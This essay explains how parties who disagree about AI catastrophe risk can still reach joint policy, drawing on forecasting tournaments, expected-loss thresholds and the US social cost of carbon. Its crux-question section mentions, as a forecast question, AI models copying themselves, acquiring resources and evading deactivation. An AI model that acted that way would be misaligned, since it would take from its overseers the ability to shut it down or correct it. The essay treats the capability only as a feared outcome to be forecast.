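# Making joint AI safety policy when the parties disagree about the risk

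## How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ and what a joint policy must decide

Policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) usually needs the consent of people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether they are legislators voting on a bill, governments negotiating a treaty or companies signing common commitments. Some of them put the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity at one in five or more, while others put it below one in a hundred. A joint policy is a single course of action that applies to all of them. The methods for reaching one come from statistics, economics and bargaining theory, and from long practice in climate and pandemic policy.

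The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, answer the same questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked all three groups between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe, defined as an event directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

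The institute asked experts for the probability of catastrophe under different scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises because faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow into a catastrophe, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

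People may therefore disagree about the total risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If someone accepts both medians for 2100 and treats the two scenarios as the only ones, their overall risk estimate is 9.2% if they are 90% sure of rapid progress and 2.8% if they are 10% sure. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average expert on the panel gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, though a reader of that announcement disputed this interpretation of the answers. Events have since favoured the rapid scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before that round of the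 survey had closed.

Pace explains a factor of about three in this sum, but individuals' estimates differ by far more. In the 2023 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran among AI researchers, the median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A mean that far above the median suggests a minority with very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard University, whose mean estimate was 50.5% before the event. Because these people chose to attend an event on AI risk, their answers can't be generalized to a wider population.

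Several researchers gave estimates in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a video testimony covered by The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". By contrast, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) goes further in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calling predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

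The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects to such estimates altogether, arguing in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support Hubinger's 10% and that the figure makes a wild claim sound scientific. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10–20%, partly agrees. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". They are right that nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. But a government that rejects a costly safeguard is also relying on a guess, since it acts as if the risk were too small to justify the cost.

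These numbers also describe different events. Scribner notes that by "doom" some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning is about who holds power and does not translate into a death toll. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about a broader set of outcomes, which include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years.

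| Event | Period | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | 62% (median expert) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2025–2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated single risk (panel mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid (median expert) | Forecasting Research Institute |
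| All humans die | within ten years | more than 10% (Hubinger) | Shendruk |

The 62% and the 2% come from the same panel of experts, so two negotiators who quoted these figures at each other might not disagree at all.

### Credence, expected loss and the decision threshold

A credence is the probability that a person or party assigns to an event, given what they know. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and a credence of 0.2% to odds of 1 to 499. Odds are convenient because people can update them on new evidence by multiplying. If an observation is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it multiplies anyone's odds of catastrophe by ten, whatever those odds were before.

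Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses this idea to explain why even a small contribution to safety would be worthwhile. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers is undecided about how large the risk is, and his calculation doesn't require an exact figure, but it does require the risk to be at least 0.1%. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05% cannot believe that any measure will lower it by that much.

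For that reason it is easier to describe a safeguard by the fraction of the risk it removes. Write *p* for the credence in catastrophe, *L* for the loss if it happens, *r* for the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes, and *c* for its cost. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, and it is worth its cost when this exceeds *c*. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > *c* / (*L* × *r*).

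The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the safeguard pays for itself.

Suppose two parties, A and B, must jointly decide whether to adopt a set of safeguards. A puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and B puts it at 0.2%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports similar estimates from two opposed groups of forecasters, who gave 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A and B agree on everything else. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and the safeguards would halve the risk at a loss of 20 units. The safeguards are then worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above a threshold of 20 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 4%.

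| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in catastrophe | 20% | 0.2% |
| Odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 499 |
| Expected loss without safeguards | 200 | 2 |
| Expected loss the safeguards prevent | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of the safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Net value of the safeguards | +80 | −19 |

Given their own estimates of the risk, A gains 80 from the safeguards and B loses 19, and both calculations are correct. The LEAP medians for 2100 also fall on either side of the break-even point, since the safeguards aren't worth their cost at 2% but are well worth it at 10%. With these invented costs, an expert whose estimates matched the medians would change sides on learning how fast AI was going to advance.

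### Kinds of disagreement

A and B differ only in *p*. Real parties may differ in any of the four quantities, and it is often hard to tell which. *The Methodology of Positive Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2010) divides disagreements into those about how the world works (which part of it to study, which mechanisms operate there, and what numbers to put into them) and those about values (who counts, what counts, and how much).

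Values enter the threshold mainly through *L* and *c*. Gowers's eight million are people alive today. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will set the loss far higher, and if B came to value it at more than 20,000 units instead of 1,000, B would favour the safeguards with no change in credence. Values also govern how much risk a person will accept for AI's benefits. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners and asked separately how much risk they expected and how much they could accept. The questions were modelled on the decision facing the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to weigh the chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*,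 61% of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at or above their own limit. Those respondents do not all have the same credence, since the 61% would include both a person who expects a 3% risk and tolerates 1% and a person who expects 30% and tolerates 10%.

The parties may also disagree about *r*, the share of the risk that a policy removes, and a low estimate can lead even the most worried party to reject a safeguard. If A thought the measures would remove only 5% of the risk, A would expect them to prevent a loss of 10 at a cost of 20, and would vote no. B would reject even safeguards that worked perfectly, because they would prevent an expected loss of only 2. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned had only moderate faith in ordinary precautions. Even with "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

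Judging by the debate on existential risk, little of the public argument about AI is about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The opposing sides seldom disagreed about current facts and split mostly over forecasts and causes. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Klainerman's scepticism also rests largely on a forecast,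 namely that major advances in AI will continue to need human ideas.

Podcast guests are a narrow group, and people do not always give their real reasons in public. If the finding holds more widely, though, it is fairly good news for joint policy, because later evidence can test forecasts and causal claims. Parties need to negotiate disputes about whose interests count or how much risk to accept, however much evidence arrives.

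### Tests of a defensible policy

A joint policy should pass three tests. The first is that each party can accept it on its own beliefs, because a party that cannot justify a deal to its own supporters has a strong reason to abandon it. In the example, adopting the safeguards outright fails this test because B expects to lose 19, and doing nothing fails because A expects to forgo 80. Safeguards that halved the risk at a cost below 1 would pass without any other concessions. B might also accept more costly safeguards as part of a package that included something B wanted.

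The policy should also give nobody a reason to exaggerate. Robert and Zeckhauser warn that advocates may misstate their beliefs when they expect this to shift the outcome, and that honest analysts may then slant their own findings to compensate. Suppose an official averages the two reported probabilities and adopts the safeguards if the result is above 4%. If A's true credence were 5%, an honest report would bring the average to 2.6%, and the official would not adopt the safeguards. By claiming 20%, A would raise the average to 10.1% and get them. B, knowing this, would have little reason to trust A's figure.

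Finally, the policy should respond to evidence. A threshold of 4% corresponds to odds of 1 to 24. B's odds would rise above that threshold after evidence about 21 times more likely if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. A's odds would fall to the threshold after evidence six times more likely if the world is safe than if it is not. Either could happen while a treaty or statute is in force, and a rule that nobody can revise might then bind both parties to a policy neither would still choose.

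The parties can look for such a policy in three broad ways. They can pool their credences into a single probability, for instance by averaging the probabilities or the odds, and take the action that is best given that probability. They can keep their own credences and bargain for a package of measures and concessions that each party prefers to no deal. Or they can hedge by choosing a policy that avoids very bad results whichever party is right, or one that grows stricter or looser as evidence comes in.

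## The forecasting experiments that tried to close the gap by argument

A and B could wait to make their policy until they agree about the risk. If the public dispute is mostly about forecasts and causes, as Koçak and colleagues found, then enough discussion and evidence should bring the two credences together. Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute have twice tried the discussion part, by paying people with opposed views of AI risk to argue with each other for weeks or months.

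### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Tournament organisers usually wait for events and reward whoever predicted them best, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already called such tournaments a poor fit for a field where feedback is so slow. On long-run questions the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. They also gave prizes for written explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams, and the superforecasters and experts met only in the later stages.

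*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. For human extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. After four months of discussion, "neither side materially moved the other's views," according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

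Some readers blamed the format. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The second experiment was partly a test of that complaint.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Recruitment of this group began with recommendations from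 staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two camps argued on an online forum, and moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls in which one member of each camp tried to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read a set of texts on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

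| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001%–2% | 2.4%–55% |

Argument changed the estimates even less than the table suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

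Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one exception. The concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they listed the case for worry. This argument mirrors the sceptics' leading one, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives a small number, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the chain ends in extinction or survival.

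### Scoring the crux questions

The participants also had to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for roughly one-hour forecasts.

For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their credence in catastrophe if the answer was yes. Together with their current credence, these numbers determine their credence after a "no", because the current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the two later ones. For example, someone might put catastrophe at 20%, see a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and expect to go up to 28% if it did. After a "no", their credence must be (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%.

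The score, called the value of information, is the expected size of the move. With *p* for the present credence, *k* for the chance of a yes, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ for the credences after a yes and a no, it is

*k* × D(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *k*) × D(*q*₀, *p*),

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues then divided this by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. The example comes out at about 2%. In other words, the answer should remove about a fiftieth of the person's uncertainty, and that was enough to rank among the better questions for the concerned group.

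Each camp would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030, which scored 1.15% of the maximum. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. That question scored 2.43%, but such a change would not move the median sceptic at all. Some questions common in public debate were uninformative to the median member of either camp, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed.

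A question can change people's views without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also scored each question on how much it would do so for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The study calls the median pair on this question Blake, the sceptic, and Yael, the concerned participant.

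| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Only a no would narrow the gap, and nobody can declare one before the end of 2030. A yes could come on any day until then and would widen the gap.

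These moves are also too small to cross the 4% threshold in the two-party example. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. If it did not, the median concerned participant's estimate would still be almost 23%. Only one of the 37 questions has an answer that would move either group's median across 4%. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to accept a theoretical solution to it, the concerned group's median would fall to 2%. That group put the chance of that happening at 5%.

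There are reasons to distrust such figures. Concerned participants were asked to consider whether AI would cause two successive disasters with growing death tolls. When they spent ten minutes on the question, their median credence in existential catastrophe, assuming AI did cause the disasters, was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, below their initial estimate. Nobody asked participants how they would react if several cruxes came out the same way, which might change their views much more than any single crux.

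### Why the gap persisted

One explanation is that the two sides began with different priors, the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with identical priors cannot knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it looks doubtful here. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so they disagreed about what would follow.

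Less flatteringly, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The overestimates are harder to explain without such bias, but the pattern of extreme forecasts is weak evidence of it, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come late would forecast the same way.

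Alternatively, the camps may agree about the danger but disagree about when it will come. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
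| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups nearly agree when the forecast covers a wider list of outcomes over a thousand years. Most of the convergence comes from the wider list. The concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but for the wider list by the same date it was less than five times theirs. The longer horizon removes most of the remaining gap, but this is of little use to negotiators, because a sceptic who expects trouble in the year 2400 has little reason to pay for safeguards now.

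Selection must also account for some of the gap. The 2023 study recruited people because they disagreed, so its 22 participants cannot show how far apart the two professions are. The tournament did not recruit by opinion, but about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a grave risk. About half of the experts also dropped out. This may well have inflated the experts' median, but selection does not explain why participants in both experiments held to their forecasts once they began to argue.

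This kind of stubbornness is common in research. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the forecasters, these scholars could run a study and look at the result.

### Waiting for the evidence

Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both camps underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across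 four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes and the experts 24.6%.

A concerned negotiator could fairly cite these results, but they do not settle who is right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with people's estimates of long-term risk. That comparison includes questions on hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so it could hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk, but four benchmarks are too few to establish one.

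People who accept the same evidence can still draw opposite conclusions from it. When asked how economic growth above 15% in a single year would affect their estimates, ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as proof that such AI had arrived.

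B should also expect never to vote for the safeguards, whichever question A and B choose. B's current credence of 0.2% must equal the average of the credences B might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. B can therefore give at most a 5% chance to ever reaching the 4% threshold for supporting the safeguards, because 5% of 4% is already 0.2%. Until B reaches that threshold, there are no safeguards, which is the policy B already prefers.

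People may change their minds more easily than they predict. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates within two months because governments had begun to take an interest. A joint policy should allow for such changes, but it has to work while the parties still disagree.

Joint policy may be less hopeless than the credences suggest, because many sceptics found their own estimates alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance. The sceptics also gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. Safeguards against misuse might therefore win sceptics' support even while the two groups disagree about the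 odds of extinction.

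## How the US social cost of carbon averaged rival models

If A and B can't resolve their disagreement through argument or evidence in time, they can keep their credences and average them. The United States government did something similar in 2010, when it needed a single figure for the damage done by carbon dioxide and the leading economic models differed by a factor of five.

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. It includes harm to farming, health, property and ecosystems, added up over centuries. Regulators use it to compare the climate benefits of a rule that reduces emissions with the cost of compliance. At $21 a ton, a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions has $21 million in climate benefits.

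Before 2008, federal agencies left the benefit of cutting carbon emissions out of their cost-benefit analyses. A federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule for that reason in November 2007, according to Harvard EELP's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2017). Agencies then chose their own figures. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists several. The Department of Transportation used both $2 and $33 a ton in one car rule, the Department of Energy used a range from $0 to $20, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested $40 and $68. In 2009 the White House brought 12 agencies and offices together to agree on common values.

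### Why the estimates differed

The estimates differed partly because the $2 figure included only harm within the United States, while the $33 figure included harm worldwide. The working group chose the global measure because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and because the United States needs other countries to cut their emissions too. It estimated that damage within the United States would be 7% to 23% of the global figure.

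The rest came largely from the models. The group used the three that economists cited most: William Nordhaus's DICE, Chris Hope's PAGE, and Richard Tol's FUND. All three convert emissions into warming and warming into economic loss, but they handle the loss very differently. In DICE, losses rise with the square of the temperature change and include an allowance for catastrophe based on a survey of experts. PAGE includes a random chance of catastrophe above some threshold temperature, but assumes that rich countries can eventually avoid up to 90% of their economic losses from warming beyond 2°C. FUND adds up the effects on separate sectors, such as agriculture and energy, and leaves out catastrophes. Under its default assumptions, warming of up to about 3°C benefits the world on balance, partly because extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow.

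Modellers had little data to settle these differences, since nobody has observed a modern economy at 3°C or more of warming. The group said it could find no better way to translate warming into losses "short of launching our own research program". It therefore kept all three models and gave them equal weight.

### The 2010 calculation

The group's analysts first made the models comparable by feeding them the same inputs, and then worked through these steps:

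1. They took five scenarios for population, income and emissions up to 2100 and extended them to 2300. Four assumed no new climate policy, and the fifth assumed that greenhouse gases would level off.
2. They agreed on a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It had a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C, and no chance of one above 10°C.
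3. For each model and scenario, they drew a climate sensitivity at random and calculated the damage in every future year, once with the scenario's emissions and once with a little more carbon dioxide in a chosen year. The difference was the damage from the extra emissions.
4. They converted those future damages into a present value at a discount rate of 2.5%, 3% or 5% a year, and divided by the amount of extra carbon dioxide.
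5. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the 15 pairs of model and scenario, which produced 150,000 estimates at each discount rate.
6. They merged the 150,000 estimates into one distribution, with equal weight on every model and scenario, and took the mean.

The table gives the results for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. Each model's figure is its average over the five scenarios.

| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | All models |
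| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $9.0 | $6.5 | −$1.4 | $4.7 |
| 3% | $28.3 | $29.9 | $6.0 | $21.4 |
| 2.5% | $42.2 | $49.4 | $13.6 | $35.1 |

Agencies were to use $21 as the central value and to test their conclusions at $5, $35 and $65. The group added the $65 value, the 95th percentile at the 3% rate, to represent worse damage than expected. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, 2011) reports a median of $14 and a 5th percentile of −$9 for the same distribution. A minority of very high results therefore pulled the mean 50% above the median.

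Greenstone and his colleagues, who had all taken part in the process, also show how the number could decide a policy. New greenhouse gas standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016 would cost about $346 billion in technology and bring $278 billion in benefits unrelated to climate, a net loss of $68 billion. Valued at the central figure, the avoided emissions added $177 billion and turned the loss into a gain of $108 billion. Scaling that benefit by each model's own figure for 2010 gives a rough idea of what the averaging did. A regulator who trusted only FUND would have counted about $49 billion and rejected the standards, whereas one who trusted DICE or PAGE would have approved them. (The sum leaves out more than $1.5 trillion in fuel savings, because economists disagree about how far car buyers already take these into account.)

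### The linear pool

Statisticians call this kind of average a linear pool. Suppose that *n* parties assign the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to an event, and that their views receive weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, none of them negative, which sum to one. The pooled probability is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The working group applied the same formula to whole distributions by averaging their probabilities for each level of damage. The mean of the merged distribution is therefore the weighted average of the separate means, which is why $21.4 is the average of $28.3, $29.9 and $6.0.

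With equal weights, A's 20% and B's 0.2% give a pool of 10.1%. That is well above the 4% threshold, so the parties adopt the safeguards.

They would reach the same verdict by averaging what each of them expects to gain. A party with credence *p* expects the safeguards to be worth *p* × *r* × *L* − *c*, where *r* is the share of the risk they remove, *L* the loss and *c* the cost. If the parties agree on *r*, *L* and *c*, it makes no difference whether they average before or after this calculation:

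*w*₁(*p*₁*rL* − *c*) + *w*₂(*p*₂*rL* − *c*) = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂)*rL* − *c*.

In the example, A expects to gain 80 and B expects to lose 19, an average of +30.5. The pooled probability gives the same result, since 10.1% × 500 − 20 = +30.5. So when the parties share the same stakes, the linear pool selects the policy with the highest weighted total of expected gains, where each party's gain is calculated from its own beliefs. B might accept the pool as a standing rule for many decisions, hoping to win some of the others, but it cannot defend this decision on its own beliefs.

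The equivalence fails when the parties value the loss differently. Suppose A valued the loss at 180 units and B still valued it at 1,000. A would expect the safeguards to prevent a loss of 18 at a cost of 20, and would vote against them, as would B. But an official who averaged the probabilities to 10.1% and the losses to 590 would expect the safeguards to prevent a loss of almost 30, and would adopt them against the wishes of both. The official has combined A's high probability with B's high valuation, although neither party holds both. The working group avoided this problem by fixing the discount rate before it merged the models, so each of its three pools combined different views of the facts under one assumption about the value of the future.

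### Weaknesses of the pool

When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the highest one largely determines a linear pool. If B's credence fell from 0.2% to one in a million, the pool would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%. With one A and four Bs, the pool would be 4.16%, still high enough for the safeguards to be adopted. Someone who cares about expected losses may find this reasonable, since ignoring a real 20% risk is a much worse mistake than wasting 20 units. B will reply that a very low estimate can rest on good evidence, and that the pool is almost the same whether B considers the harm unlikely or practically impossible.

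The weights are also hard to justify. The working group considered assigning different probabilities to its scenarios but found too little information to do so. As Greenstone and colleagues note, weighting the five scenarios equally in effect gives each a probability of 20%. The choice of models matters even more. At the 3% rate, DICE and PAGE alone average $29. Their damage estimates are so similar that the group could have treated them as two versions of one view. Giving that view the same weight as FUND would have produced an average of $17.5. A and B would face the same problem if A's side sent three organisations to the talks and B's side sent one. Weighting the four organisations equally would then produce a pooled estimate of about 15%. In this example the verdict changes only if A's weight falls below 19%, but in closer cases it could depend on which organisations take part.

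A can also shift the pool much further than B by exaggerating. The pool rises from 10.1% to 50.1% if A claims to be certain of catastrophe, but falls only to 10% if B claims that catastrophe is impossible. Taking the median of all the reports would limit this effect, because a party already above the median cannot raise it by reporting a higher number. But the median of one A and four Bs is 0.2%, whatever A reports. The climate modellers had less scope for such tactics, because the group chose models already in wide use and set the most important inputs itself. Linear pools also fail to update consistently on new evidence, which is one reason to average odds instead.

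### Averaging discount rates

The discount rate affected the social cost of carbon even more than the choice of model did. Raising the rate from 2.5% to 5% cut the average from $35 to $5. The working group averaged the models' estimates but reported a separate average for each discount rate, because economists had not agreed on the right rate.

Economists often calculate a discount rate as *ρ* + *η* × *g*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, *η* measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer, and *ρ* is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, set *ρ* at 0.1% a year and *η* at 1, which with growth of 1.3% gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2, which with the same growth gives 4.1%. A thousand dollars of damage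 a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $18 at Nordhaus's. *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy* (Heal and Millner, 2014) reports that Stern's social cost of carbon was more than ten times Nordhaus's, mostly because of the difference in discount rates.

A group that wants a compromise could average the discount rates or average the discount factors, which are the present values of a dollar of future damage. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that averaging the factors gives an effective rate that falls over time. The table shows this for two invented rates, 1% and 5%, with equal weights.

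| Years until the damage | Value today of $1,000 at 1% | At 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $905 | $614 | $760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $370 | $8 | $189 | 1.7% |
| 300 | $51 | less than 1 cent | $25 | 1.2% |

Averaging the rates would give 3% at every date, and the damage a century away would be worth $52 instead of $189. The discount factors behave like the credences in a linear pool. At long horizons the 5% rate adds almost nothing to the average discount factor, so the lowest rate largely determines the result, just as A's credence does in the pool of A and B.

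Weitzman's argument concerned uncertainty about future interest rates, which is a question of fact. The working group used it to justify its lowest rate, 2.5%. Heal and Millner extend the reasoning to disagreement about *ρ*, which they regard as an ethical judgement on which reasonable people differ, like a view on the death penalty. They ask which rate would represent a population whose members hold different values of *ρ* and share out consumption efficiently, so that nobody could gain without someone else losing. If a fraction *w*ᵢ of the population has the rate *ρ*ᵢ, the group's rate after *t* years is

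*ρ*(*t*) = Σ *ρ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *y*ᵢ, with *y*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ × e^(−*ρ*ᵢ*t*))^(1/*η*).

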